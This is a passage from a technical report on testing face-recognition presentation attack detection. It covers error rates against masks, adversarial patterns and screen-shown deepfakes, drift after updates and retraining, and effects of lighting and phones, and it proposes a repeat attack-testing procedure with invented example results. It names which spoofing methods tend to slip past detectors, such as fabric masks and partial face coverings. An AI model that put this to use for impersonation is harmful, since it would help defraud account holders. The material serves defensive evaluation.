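The researchers then ran five published detectors that had not been trained on these masks. They used four versions of each detector, each trained on a different set of three public datasets, and averaged the results. They reported the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. For masks that volunteers wore on the face, the five detectors' rates were 2.0%, 3.4%, 9.1%, 12.6% and 17.4%. The highest rate in the study was 28.4%, for masks on the back of volunteers' heads.

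The variation between versions is more worrying than the 17.4% itself. The standard deviation across the four versions was 20.8 percentage points, so the same algorithm could be good or useless depending on its training data. The ranking of detectors also changed with how the attacker used the mask. The detector that scored 2.0% when volunteers wore the mask scored 6.7% when a mannequin wore it, worse than another detector's 4.2%.

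The study measured only PAD, so it does not show how often a matcher would have accepted the masks as the people they depicted. The genuine selfies came from the phone's front camera and the back-of-head attacks from its rear camera, which may have raised or lowered the error rates for those attacks. At least one certified product had already been tested with a fabric mask, in BixeLab's 2023 test of BRYK.ID. But anybody can now order a nylon mask, and a test that used only paper and silicone masks would not include it.

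Guo and colleagues argue that high-fidelity masks make reliable clues hard to find in visible light alone. However, the best impersonation detector at NIST caught every silicone mask, and both detectors from 2026 did almost as well with silicone masks they had not trained on. The most realistic artefact is therefore not necessarily the most likely to get through, and a cheap covering over part of the face can be harder to detect.

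Conventional PAD works on an image cropped to the face, which removes most of the evidence that the face is printed on a shirt. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* adds a separate check of whether the face is in a plausible position. The check can run before conventional PAD, and it caught every shirt in the researchers' database. This result covers one species in one database, so it is weak evidence about other shirts and settings, but it suggests that a vendor can sometimes close a newly discovered gap with a fairly simple addition.

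### Adversarial patterns and live faces

A person wearing an adversarial pattern presents a live face, so traces of paper or a screen may be missing or confined to a small area. The pattern also often targets the matcher, which a test of PAD alone does not cover. A system could therefore detect every print and mask in a certification test and still be vulnerable to glasses with an adversarial pattern. BixeLab's list of 14 attack species for BRYK.ID contained no adversarial pattern.

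Physical experiments in face recognition began in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that work on glasses and stickers has achieved significant results, but that capture conditions weaken the attacks and an ordinary person may struggle to make a good enough copy. A success rate from a controlled trial is therefore probably an upper estimate for a casual attacker.

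More recent experiments show that current matchers remain vulnerable. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested a printed pattern designed to stop a matcher from recognising the wearer. The pattern was highly effective against a state-of-the-art matcher, both in simulation and when people wore it. It also worked against a second matcher that was not used to design it, so operators cannot rely on keeping their choice of matcher secret. Because the pattern prevents recognition, the result matters more for watchlists than for phone unlocking. It applies to the matcher rather than to PAD.

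Whether PAD detects the pattern seems to depend largely on its shape. Wei and colleagues report that anti-spoofing (PAD) defences limit flat accessories, which also work less well against commercial systems. Textured three-dimensional attachments did better, getting past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests. These results show that the weakness extends beyond academic software, but not how many attempts the researchers needed.

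Testers also have to decide which PAD result counts as correct. PAD may correctly detect that the wearer is a living person, but the presentation is still an attack under ISO's definition, so classifying it as genuine is an error. IAPAR (or, for a watchlist, ISO's concealment rate) is more informative here than APCER.

New attacks may be easier to develop against a system that never changes, because a pattern that works once is likely to keep working under similar conditions. The same stability makes results from a fixed attack set easy to interpret.

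### Generated faces on screens

Generated video, often called a deepfake, counts as a presentation attack when the attacker plays it on a screen in front of the camera. PAD may detect the screen, which is absent when the attacker injects the video.

The clearest effect of new software on presentation attacks is that the attacker needs less material. FIDO's Level B assumes that an attacker may have to get a video or a high-quality photo of the victim. Software can now turn a single photo into a moving face, so a picture from social media may be enough. The system could stop the resulting video as often as it stops an ordinary recording, but many more people can now attempt the attack. A product certified before FIDO added deepfake videos in 2023 may never have been tested against one.

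Showing a generated face on a screen does not necessarily make the attack harder to detect, because the screen's edges, reflections and pixels are still in front of the camera. The detectors that had replay errors of 2.6% to 17.9% on SiW-Mv2 were trained without any replays. Commercial products have almost certainly been trained on replays, so a generated video should differ less from their training data than an attack made with a new material would.

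Detectors built to recognise generated faces are not designed to catch physical attacks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* that researchers have mostly developed methods for detecting physical artefacts and digital forgeries separately, and that neither kind copes well with the other's attacks. A deepfake detector might pass an authentic recording of the victim on a tablet, because nothing in the recording is fake. An operator who adds a deepfake detector should still repeat the print, screen and mask attacks.

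Active PAD requires the user to move on request, for example by blinking or turning their head. This defeats most ordinary recordings, because they cannot respond. With a real-time face swap, the attacker makes the movement and the software puts the victim's face over the attacker's. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) evaluates interactive liveness checks against such attacks. A product that relied on these requests when it was certified may therefore lose much of their protection, even if its code has not changed.

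It is still hard to say how much generated content raises the success rate of attacks shown on a screen. SiW-Mv2 has a category for replays but none for generated video. To measure this, a tester would have to show the system recorded and generated videos of the same people on the same screen, under the same lighting. If only the generated videos got through more often, the content would be the likely cause. If both did, the tester would look first at the screen or how it was presented.

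## Changes in software, devices and surroundings

Face recognition systems usually change after deployment. Vendors release new versions, operators adjust thresholds, customers buy new phones, and people take selfies in places that no laboratory tested. These changes can make a system better at stopping attacks, but they can also make it accept prints or screens that it used to reject. A new kind of mask, by contrast, exposes a weakness the system already had. Operators mostly hear about harm to honest users, because successful attackers do not report their attacks.

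### New versions of PAD and the matcher

Windows Hello, the face sign-in on Windows computers, usually uses an infrared camera alongside a colour one. In its April 2025 update, Microsoft began requiring the face to be visible to a colour camera. It linked the change to a flaw that let an attacker with local access pass as someone else. Tenable's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025) lists the flaw as inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations". Microsoft has not explained how the attack works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a presentation attack or an injection attack.

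The update also affected honest users. According to heise online's *Windows*, face sign-in stopped working in dark rooms, where a colour camera returns only shades of grey. Many people noticed the problem before they knew why. Some found a device setting that restored sign-in in the dark, so two computers with the same version of Windows may now behave differently. A tester who records only the version number would miss this difference, and one who tests honest users only in a bright room would not notice any change after the update.

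After an update adds an optional protection, a phone's resistance to attack also depends on whether its owner turns that protection on. In 2019, face unlock on Google's Pixel 4 phone worked even when the owner was asleep. Biometric Update's *Google and Samsung plan biometric software updates to address security issues* reported that Google planned to let users require open eyes.

Matcher updates are easier to overlook because they don't change PAD's error rates. In the earlier example of 150 printed photos, the matcher rejected three that PAD had passed. Suppose the vendor releases a matcher that works better with poor-quality pictures, to help customers whose passport photo is ten years old. The new matcher might also accept those three prints. APCER would stay at 8% while IAPAR rose from 6% to 8%, and a test of PAD alone would show no change. A new matcher could also lower IAPAR if it were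 better at distinguishing the victim from a mask that only roughly resembles them. The operator has to test the full system to find out how IAPAR changed.

### Forgetting after retraining

Vendors retrain PAD to catch new attacks, but this can make it worse at catching old ones. If a vendor continues training a neural network on images of a new mask only, the training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce errors on that mask. This can change the weights that helped the network recognise printed photos, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

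In *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the obvious remedy, training on old and new images together, is often impractical because retraining from scratch is expensive and privacy law typically prevents developers from keeping old face images without strict safeguards and consent. Their method, SVLP-IL, learns from one dataset at a time without going back to earlier ones.

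SVLP-IL starts from CLIP, the general image-and-text model that the two 2026 detectors also used. It compares each selfie with text descriptions of a real and a fake face and picks the closer match. For each new dataset, it learns a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, that adapt CLIP to that dataset's cameras, lighting and attacks. It then freezes those prompts so that later training cannot change them. Other text prompts are shared across all datasets. When a new selfie arrives, the method uses the prompts from the dataset whose images the selfie most resembles.

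The prompts protect only part of what the network has learned, because training also changes CLIP's own weights. After each dataset, the method therefore estimates how important each weight was, from how strongly the errors on that dataset respond to small changes in it. It marks the most important half of the weights for protection and adds a penalty for moving them later:

total loss = loss on the new dataset + ½ × Σ F(j,i) × (θ(i) − θ\*(j,i))²

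Here θ(i) is the current value of weight i, θ\*(j,i) is its value at the end of training on earlier dataset j, and F(j,i) is its importance for that dataset. The sum runs over all earlier datasets and all protected weights. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 100, but only 0.005 if its importance is 1. Training therefore tends to change the weights that mattered least for the earlier datasets. The protected set can only grow, so a long series of updates could leave the network less able to learn.

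Li and colleagues trained detectors on four public datasets in sequence, starting with MSU-MFSD and ending with OULU-NPU. The table gives each detector's half total error rate (HTER), with the first three columns of figures showing the error on MSU-MFSD as training went on and the last showing the error on OULU-NPU.

| Training | Oldest, after 2 datasets | Oldest, after 3 | Oldest, after 4 | Newest, after 4 |
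|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets together | 0.43% | 0.81% | 2.82% | 1.12% |
| One at a time, no protection | 6.07% | 6.07% | 9.76% | 0.00% |
| One at a time, SVLP-IL | 0.43% | 0.43% | 2.38% | 2.59% |

Without protection against forgetting, the detector learned the newest dataset perfectly, but its error on the oldest rose to almost 10%. SVLP-IL kept that error at 2.38% and did slightly worse on the newest dataset. Forgetting explains only part of the rise, since the detector trained on all the datasets together also went from 0.43% to 2.82% on the oldest. Seven other methods for training in sequence had errors of 10.6% to 19.9% on the oldest dataset, worse than training with no protection, so a vendor cannot assume that a method of this kind will help.

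Nearly all of SVLP-IL's gain came from the oldest dataset. After training on all four datasets, its error on the second was 2.14%, the same as without protection, and its error on the third was 1.28%, compared with 1.03% without protection. Li and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Another experiment more closely resembles a vendor's response to a new attack. The detector first learned to detect printed photos from one dataset, then screen replays from another. Without protection against forgetting, its error on prints afterwards was 14.18%, compared with 0.84% with SVLP-IL and 0.07% when it was trained on both datasets together. When other datasets were used for the prints and replays, the unprotected detector's error on prints was only 3.67%. How much a detector forgets therefore depends heavily on the particular images, and an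 operator cannot predict it just from knowing that the vendor retrained the detector.

Because HTER is the average of APCER and BPCER, it does not show which of them increased. An HTER of 14.18% could mean that the detector missed about 28% of prints and rejected no genuine users, or that it missed no prints and rejected about 28% of genuine users. Either result would matter to an operator, but only missed prints would help an attacker.

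Commercial systems may forget old attacks less than these detectors do, because vendors can keep images of the attacks they stage with consenting staff. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini et al., 2025) describes a simple and effective way to use such images, called replay, in the neighbouring field of detecting generated images. The developer stores some old examples and mixes them into each new round of training. Operators rarely know whether their vendor does this, so when a vendor announces that a new version catches more masks, the operator still has to repeat the print and screen attacks, even though these seem least worth testing.

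### Lighting and automatic capture

A system's surroundings can change its behaviour even when its software stays the same. The best measurement of this comes from Howard and colleagues at the US contractor SAIC and the US Department of Homeland Security. Their September 2024 test covered nine commercial PAD systems and 634 volunteers, who used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Eight of the systems were in active use, and all the vendors claimed that their systems could detect highly sophisticated attacks.

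The researchers compared three ways of taking the selfie:

- In office light, a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture. The light was 600 to 650 lux.
- In low light, the staff did the same at 0 to 20 lux.
- With automatic capture, the volunteer followed instructions on the screen and an app took the picture once the face was centred and large enough. The light was again 600 to 650 lux.

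All the volunteers did the automatic capture, and about half also did the other two. Howard and colleagues took each system's highest BPCER over the three phones and checked whether it stayed below 3%, a limit the department had used in an earlier evaluation. If a system gave no answer, they counted it as rejecting the user.

| PAD system | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
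| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Share below 3% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

Seven of the nine systems met the limit in office light, four met it with automatic capture, and only system G met it in low light. A good result in office light did not reliably predict good results in the other conditions. System C rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected two thirds of the people who used the iPhone. Unusually, system B did worst in office light.

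A few very bad results pull up the averages, which were 4% in office light, 8% with automatic capture and 14% in low light. To estimate what happens to a typical system, Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the conditions from the effects of the vendor and the phone. With p as the probability that the system rejects a genuine user, the model is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −4.27 + vendor effect + phone effect + condition effect

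The condition effect is 0 for office light, 0.70 for automatic capture and 1.40 for low light. For a typical vendor and phone, whose effects are zero, the formula gives a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Relative to office light, automatic capture doubles the odds of rejecting a genuine user and low light quadruples them. Both effects are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

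The figure for automatic capture reflects other changes besides the absence of staff. The light in that part of the test was warmer in colour and came more from the front, and the app cropped the pictures differently, so the study does not show how much of the doubling came from the app. But a bank that moves account opening from a branch to customers' homes changes all of these at once, so the combined effect is probably the one it needs to know.

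Howard and colleagues compared conditions, and their results show how much BPCER could shift if those conditions changed, for example if more customers began opening accounts in the evening. The results don't show that any system got worse over time, because the team collected all the images in one month.

The study also did not include any attacks. Darkness could hide the edges and reflections that reveal a screen, which would raise APCER. It could also lower the scores of both real faces and artefacts, so that PAD rejected more of both. An operator whose customers often take selfies in the dark should therefore repeat some of the attacks in the dark too.

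### New phones and operating systems

In the same study, performance depended heavily on the phone. In low light, system C rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. System F performed worst on the Galaxy in low light, but with automatic capture it performed worst on the iPhone, so an operator could not have solved the problem by excluding one phone.

Howard and colleagues conclude that performance varies almost as much between phones as between vendors, which slightly overstates the variation between phones. In office light, the model gives a BPCER of 0.3% for a vendor one standard deviation better than average and 6.3% for a vendor one standard deviation worse. The corresponding figures for phones are 0.5% and 3.9%. On the scale that the model uses, phones vary about two thirds as much as vendors. This is still a lot of variation, and customers choose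 their own phones.

A bank's error rate can change simply because its customers buy different phones. With automatic capture, system D rejected 5% of genuine users on the iPhone, 14% on the Pixel and 21% on the Galaxy. A hypothetical bank where 60% of customers had the iPhone and 20% had each of the others would reject 10% of genuine users. If 60% had the Galaxy and 20% had each of the others, it would reject 16.4%. APCER would change in the same way if an artefact worked better on one phone than another. An attacker can also pick the phone on which the artefact works best, so the operator needs the result for each phone as well as the average.

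Operating systems matter because apps often use their built-in software. The app in the study used Apple's software to find the face on the iPhone and Google's on the other two devices, and the two programs cropped the pictures differently. If Apple or Google changed that software, PAD would receive a different picture even though its vendor had changed nothing. Different cropping could also affect how well PAD detects attacks, as the zoomed-in prints in NIST's evaluation suggest.

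Some banking apps rely on the phone's own face unlock, so their security depends on what each phone maker built. Google sorts the biometric systems of Android phones into classes. Axworthy reports in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* that Class 3 systems must accept no more than 7% of attacks, while Class 1 systems accept 20% or more. Android does not let other companies' apps use Class 1 to sign people in. When the article was published, the Co-operative Bank accepted only Class 3 and Nationwide accepted Class 2 as well, while several other banks allowed face recognition only on iPhones. Such rules keep protecting the bank when a customer switches to a weaker phone.

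### Complaints and looser thresholds

Rejections of genuine users can lead an operator to weaken its defence against attackers. System F in the SAIC study rejected 39% of genuine users on the iPhone with automatic capture. Howard and colleagues point out that genuine users make up most of the traffic, so the people who run a system feel pressure to make it easier for them to use. They warn that loosening a fragile system to keep BPCER low can also make it worse at detecting attacks in good conditions.

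In the earlier example with ten selfies and ten prints, the threshold is 0.60. Suppose the same ten people now take their selfies in the evening, and poor light lowers each score by 0.20. The operator drops the threshold to 0.40 to stop the complaints. The attacker presents the same prints as before, in daylight.

| | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Evening selfies rejected | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
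| Daylight selfies rejected | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Daylight prints accepted | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The lower threshold brings evening rejections back to their previous level, but the system now accepts four times as many prints. The problem arose only in the dark, but the threshold applies to everybody, so attackers benefit too. Asking customers to turn on a light would have fixed the poor pictures without helping attackers, and a more robust PAD product would have needed less intervention.

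Operators seldom publish changes to their thresholds, so we don't know how often thresholds change. A British case involves the matcher rather than PAD, but it shows how quickly a threshold can change. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned from a review in September 2024 that their face search was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. An evaluation run between the two decisions would have tested a setting that lasted only weeks.

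A phone's security setting can also determine whether an attack works. TechSpot's *Photos unlock 40% of Android phones with face recognition* reports that in 2019 tests by the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond, photos unlocked three LG models and the Honor 7A on a lower security setting but not on the highest.

### Photo tests of phones since 2019

For years, consumer groups have tested phones by holding a photo of the owner in front of the locked phone. These tests are the closest thing to a long public series of presentation attack tests on products in everyday use. In the 2019 Dutch test, the photo unlocked 42 of 110 phones, according to The Star's *It's easy to outsmart smartphones on facial recognition, test finds* (2019). The British group Which? began a similar series in August 2022, and its *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* reported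 that 19 of the first 48 phones accepted a printed photo.

The share has risen since then. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* gives the British results up to early 2026, with a percentage for each year but no yearly counts. Consumentenbond's *Steeds meer telefoons met falende gezichtsherkenning* (2026) gives the Dutch results for phones still on sale.

| Source and period | Phones tested | Unlocked by a photo | Share |
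|---|---|---|---|
| The Star, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, first round from August 2022 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Speight, 2023 | Not given | Not given | 53% |
| Speight, 2024 | Not given | Not given | 72% |
| Speight, 2025 | Not given | Not given | 63% |
| Speight, all phones since October 2022 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

These figures describe the market rather than drift in individual phones. The testers mostly try new models, so a higher share in 2024 means that more of the phones they chose that year had weak face unlock. Cheap phones with a single ordinary camera fail often, so a year with more of them in the sample will look worse. In the Dutch results, Motorola, Oppo and Redmi account for 53 of the 92 failures.

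The reported failure rate also depends on how testers count. Consumentenbond's *Gezichtsherkenning vaak niet veilig* (2026) reported in June that 53% of the tested phones then on sale failed, compared with 40% three years earlier. The organisation's July release reported that 92 of 133 phones (69%) failed, which TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) compared with 43% three years earlier. Consumentenbond did not explain the difference. It probably comes from which phones each count included, since the share of weak phones can hardly have risen by 16 percentage points in a few weeks.

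Testers can also disagree about the same phone. The British laboratory unlocked two Nokia models with a printed photo, but HMD Global, which makes Nokia phones, told Axworthy that it had found no problem in its own tests with printed pictures. The quality of the print, the lighting or the software version could each explain the difference, but neither side published enough detail to identify the cause.

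The tests show that a maker's past results are a poor guide to how its next phone will perform. Every OnePlus phone passed the Dutch test in 2019, but the OnePlus 15 failed in both countries. Samsung improved in the British tests, where the Galaxy S26 series passed after phones in the S25 range had failed. Neither group reports repeating the photo test on the same phone after a software update, so Galaxy S25 owners cannot tell from these tests whether Samsung has since fixed the problem.

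## How to run a repeat attack test on a deployed system

An operator that wants to know whether its own system has changed needs a more careful procedure than a consumer group that buys a phone and holds up a photo, and the published standards give only limited help. According to CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), a European specification for evaluating biometric products, the ISO performance standards it builds on don't cover operational evaluations. The clearest requirement for a running service comes from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Its 2021 rules for remote identity checks require the provider to write a plan for testing how well its service detects impersonation, and to measure the service's error rates in practice. The rules recommend ISO's standard for the attacks but leave most of the design to the provider.

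### Deciding what to test

A bank should test the app its customers download, on phones like theirs, with the live servers, the current thresholds and the staff who review doubtful cases. A test on the vendor's demonstration version can miss the settings that matter most. In July 2024, Vietnam made biometric checks compulsory for bank transfers of 10 million dong (about $393) or more, and some banks saw ten times their usual app traffic. A deputy governor of the central bank said that static images had passed the checks only at a few banks, which had temporarily disabled their biometric tools to let transactions through (Son, 2024, *SBV blames high traffic for bank biometric teething troubles*). A laboratory test of the same software would not have revealed this. It makes sense to run part of each round at a busy hour, and to ask the engineers what the app does when the PAD server doesn't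 respond.

The state of the device also affects the test. Motorola told Speight that its phones ask for a code after a restart or after more than four hours without use, so a tester who restarts the phone before each attack would never get to test face unlock.

In what ANSSI calls a hybrid service, only a human operator can declare a check successful, after looking at the automatic results and verifying the data personally. Testers should record what PAD, the matcher and the reviewer each decided. Suppose testers present a fabric mask 225 times. PAD passes 18 attacks, the matcher accepts 14 of those, and reviewers reject 9 of the 14. APCER is then 8%, the automatic part lets through 6.2%, and the complete service lets through 2.2%. If the bank tracked only the 2.2% figure, PAD could start passing twice as many attacks without anyone noticing, as long as reviewers rejected the extra ones.

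Before the first attack, the tester records the app version, the server build, both thresholds, the phone models with their operating systems, and the rules for sending cases to reviewers. An operator can't freeze a live service for the test, so the tester checks these details every day. If the vendor updates the server during the test, the tester reports the results from before and after the update separately.

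### Permission, consent and test accounts

The testers need written permission from the operator, the vendor and any company that hosts the servers, because a contract may forbid attacks and an unauthorised attack can be a crime. The permission should name the dates, testers, accounts, classes of attack and a person who can stop the test at any time.

Howard and colleagues collected selfies from volunteers with their consent and under an ethics board's oversight. Volunteers risk more in an attack test, because the testers make artefacts from their faces, and a good artefact might also unlock the volunteer's own phone. The testers should number the artefacts, lock them away between rounds and destroy them on a date the volunteers have agreed to.

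Customers' selfies are a poor substitute for images from volunteers. Customers did not agree to be the target of staged attacks, and ANSSI does not let a provider keep data meant for biometric processing for more than 96 hours, while the test images have to last for years.

The volunteers should resemble the customers. Under FIDO's rules for attack tests, each of three age groups (18 to 30, 31 to 50 and over 50) should make up 25% to 40% of the volunteers. With 15 volunteers, that means four to six in each group.

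Each volunteer applies for an account with their own genuine identity document. The bank keeps a separate list of these accounts so that it can stop credit or money from leaving them and staff can remove them afterwards. PAD, the matcher, the reviewers and the vendor should not have access to this list, because they could then treat test accounts differently from ordinary ones.

### Why a round needs two sets of attacks

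The fixed set consists of the same attack species each time, made by the same method from the same photos of the same volunteers, and presented on the same phones in the same light. If these attacks start to succeed more often, the cause must be a change in the software, the settings, the surroundings or the way the testers work. A steady result on the fixed set suggests only that the system still resists old attacks as well as it did before.

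The refreshed set covers new attacks. Testers choose a new set before each round, using recent fraud cases, published research, products on sale and additions to laboratories' lists. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* notes that passive detectors, which look for flaws in single frames, catch older face-swap tools but perform poorly against new ones, so testers have to keep up with the tools even within one class of attack. Because the set changes, error rates from two rounds are not comparable. The system may be unchanged even if 4% of last year's new attacks got through and 12% of this year's do.

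The tester should add any successful attack from the refreshed set to the fixed set, so that the operator can check in later tests whether the remedy still works. Because the fixed set grows, the tester should keep reporting results for the original species separately so that they remain comparable over time.

### A round at an invented bank

A bank lets people open accounts with a selfie. Its app takes one selfie per check, so an attempt and a transaction are the same thing. Each round uses six species of artefact, four fixed and two refreshed. For every species, the testers make one artefact of each of 15 volunteers and present it 15 times:

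15 volunteers × 15 attempts = 225 attacks per species

225 attacks × 6 species = 1,350 attacks per round

The 15 attempts are split evenly across three phones that many customers own. On each phone, three attempts are made in ordinary room light and two in dim light. Three testers each present every species 75 times, 25 times on each phone. The results can then show differences between phones or testers that would be lost in an overall average.

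The volunteers also complete 30 genuine checks each, 450 in all. With only 15 people, this gives a rough BPCER at best, but it shows whether the system is working normally. If the system rejected 9 of the 450 genuine selfies in the first round and 54 in the second, any fall in successful attacks probably came from a higher threshold.

At two minutes per check, including note-taking, the attacks take 45 hours, or 15 hours per tester. The table gives invented results for two rounds and counts the attacks that the whole service accepted.

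| Species | Set | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper print | Fixed | 2 of 225 | 3 of 225 |
| Photo on a phone screen | Fixed | 4 of 225 | 19 of 225 |
| Recorded video on a tablet | Fixed | 3 of 225 | 5 of 225 |
| Paper mask | Fixed | 0 of 225 | 1 of 225 |
| Fabric mask | Refreshed | 9 of 225 | Moved to the fixed set for round 3 |
| Generated video on a screen | Refreshed | 6 of 225 | Not used |
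| Covering over half the face | Refreshed | Not used | 27 of 225 |
| Printed shirt | Refreshed | Not used | 0 of 225 |

The share of phone-screen photos that got through rose from 1.8% to 8.4%. The bank used the same attack both times, so it should look for an update, a changed threshold or a fault in the test. Prints and tablet videos also got through slightly more often, but differences that small could easily be chance.

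The half-face covering got through 12% of the time, the worst figure in the table. This figure can't be used to measure drift because nobody tried the covering in round 1. To find out whether the weakness is old, the testers would have to present the covering to the earlier version of the software. A bank could ask in its contract that the vendor keep a self-contained copy of each major version, like the one a FIDO laboratory gets for testing.

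### Order, genuine users and the log

Software should randomize the order of the checks, within the quotas for phones, light and testers. If the testers presented all the prints on Monday and all the masks on Thursday, any effect of a server update on Wednesday would look like a difference between prints and masks. Random order also spreads out the effects of tiredness, fading daylight and wear on the artefacts.

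The test should mix genuine checks and attacks in the same sequence, because reviewers who received only attacks from a group of accounts would soon learn to reject them all. Reviewers could still recognize the test if 1,350 attacks arrived in three days at a bank that normally gets a handful, so the attacks that go to human reviewers are best spread over several weeks.

Under CEN's specification, evaluators first test genuine users, including in conditions near the limits of what the product can handle, and use the results to plan their attacks. A bank could similarly run a few dozen checks with genuine users before the round to find the conditions in which the app performs poorly. It could then carry out some of the attacks in those conditions.

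For each check, the log should include the date and time, volunteer, artefact number, tester, phone, light, position in the random order, and the decision at each stage. The FIDO Alliance requires test equipment to record every interaction automatically and to let the tester add notes, such as that someone has just cleaned the sensor. The time until the decision is also worth recording, because attacks took longer than genuine users to satisfy the system in the 108 live sessions of *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, which included both genuine users and face-swap attacks.

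Outcomes recorded as "accepted", "rejected" or "no response" are harder to misread than "PASS". In CEN's attack tests, "PASS" means that the attack succeeded and the product is vulnerable, while in its tests of genuine users it means that the product behaved properly.

Testers should decide before the round which results they will exclude and why. In its tests of genuine users, FIDO allows exclusions only for causes that are fixed in advance and unrelated to the scores. The same rule suits attack tests, because without it a tester could find a reason to discard a successful attack. FIDO also lets a laboratory stop after three artefacts and record an IAPAR of 0% if the product does not respond at all to a certain material. This shortcut is less suitable for repeat tests because a later version might begin to respond to that material, so the tester should at least try it again in every round.

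Afterwards, the bank closes the test accounts, takes the staged attacks out of its fraud statistics and deletes the test selfies from its own servers and the vendor's, except those the volunteers have agreed to let it keep. It also has to restore every setting it changed for the test, because leaving a limit on repeated tries switched off, for example, would create a new weakness.

### Artefacts that wear out and testers who improve

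Even a fixed set of attacks changes a little over time. Paper creases and fades, masks stretch, screens get scratched, and a software update may change a tablet's brightness. The volunteers also get older, while the photos used to make the artefacts stay the same.

FIDO's laboratories can check an artefact's likeness by showing that it matches the right person on a system without PAD, and FIDO recommends making new artefacts when old ones degrade. In a repeat test, the tester should run this check on the same reference system in every round and keep the scores. If the round 2 prints match the volunteers less well than the round 1 prints did, a fall in successful attacks may be due only to the worse prints.

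Making new artefacts avoids the problem of wear, but a new batch may differ from the old one. Testers can compare the batches by presenting both in the same round, for example by using old prints for 5 of each volunteer's 15 attempts and new ones for the other 10. If the two batches succeed about equally often, the new one can replace the old. The same overlap works for phones when an old model drops out of use.

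Testers get better with practice. They learn, for example, the angle and distance at which a screen shows no reflection, and they may tell other testers. Written instructions for each species help, but they should not prescribe every movement, because FIDO wants some natural variation between presentations. It is better to let testers practise before the scored attacks begin, include at least one new tester in each round, and compare the new and experienced testers' results. If the attack success rate rises only for the experienced testers, the cause is probably their skill.

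A saved copy of the earlier software gives the best control for both problems. Suppose the bank's testers repeat the phone-screen attack on the version from round 1 and get 5 successes in 225, close to the original 4. Then the testers and artefacts have not changed much, and the new software is the likely cause of the rise to 19. If they instead get 18 on the old version, something in the test has changed. If the vendor cannot supply the old version, the bank has weaker evidence, because only the logs can separate these explanations.

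### Other ways to test

Staged attacks with volunteers are slow, and a bank can't run 1,350 of them after every update. Other methods cost less or cover more cases, but none of them replaces tests with volunteers.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying stored samples | Changes in software and thresholds, after every update | Cameras, lighting, requested movements, new attacks | Operator or vendor |
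| Live attacks with volunteers | Success rates by species on real phones | Attacks nobody thought to include, and injection | Operator |
| Unannounced tests | How reviewers and fraud staff work on an ordinary day | Small changes, because there are few attempts | Operator, or outsiders on their own initiative |
| Black-box penetration test | Routes that a skilled attacker can find, often by injection | Success rates, and changes between rounds | Often the vendor |
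| Public bounty | Unexpected methods from many people | Failed tries, and the operator's own settings | Vendor, for successes only |

A tester can replay stored samples by saving the images from one round and running them through each new version. Since the images are identical, any difference in the decisions comes from the software. Before FIDO accepts results from stored samples, the laboratory has to rerun the live transactions offline and get exactly the same sequence of decisions. Stored images also have to bypass the camera, as in an injection attack, so the live service should reject them. The vendor therefore has to provide a separate test interface, and the operator has to trust that it runs the same software as the live service.

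Stored samples also lose their value if the vendor trains on them. For this reason, Howard and colleagues consider public datasets of limited use for testing commercial products, and recommend new data or collections developers have never had access to.

Unannounced tests are mainly useful for checking the human part of a service. *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022) describes how researchers from the club, a German hackers' association, got past established video identification services, in which an employee or software checks a person and their identity document over video. The researchers followed the process to the end and reached a test person's electronic health record, so health insurers learned more than they would have from a PAD error rate. A service's operator can run a similar test by having a few testers apply as ordinary customers and telling only a couple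 of managers.

In a black-box penetration test, the testers get no inside information and look for any way in. Citadelo's *Putting Innovatrics to the Test* (July 2026) describes a 16-day test of the face check in an identity verification product from Innovatrics. The testers used only public documentation, the ordinary app and public interfaces. They worked mainly on Android and looked only briefly at the iPhone version. They got past some of the app's protections on a phone they controlled, but all three of their methods of feeding in false images failed. Citadelo attributes the failures largely to checks on the server.

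This is good evidence about injection by one capable team with about three weeks. It doesn't cover masks or prints, because Citadelo presented no artefacts to the camera. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reported that Innovatrics covered those separately by renewing its Level 2 PAD certification at the French laboratory CLR Labs. Citadelo also gives no count of attempts and no rejection rate for genuine users, so a second 16-day test in 2027 could find a way in but could not show a gradual change.

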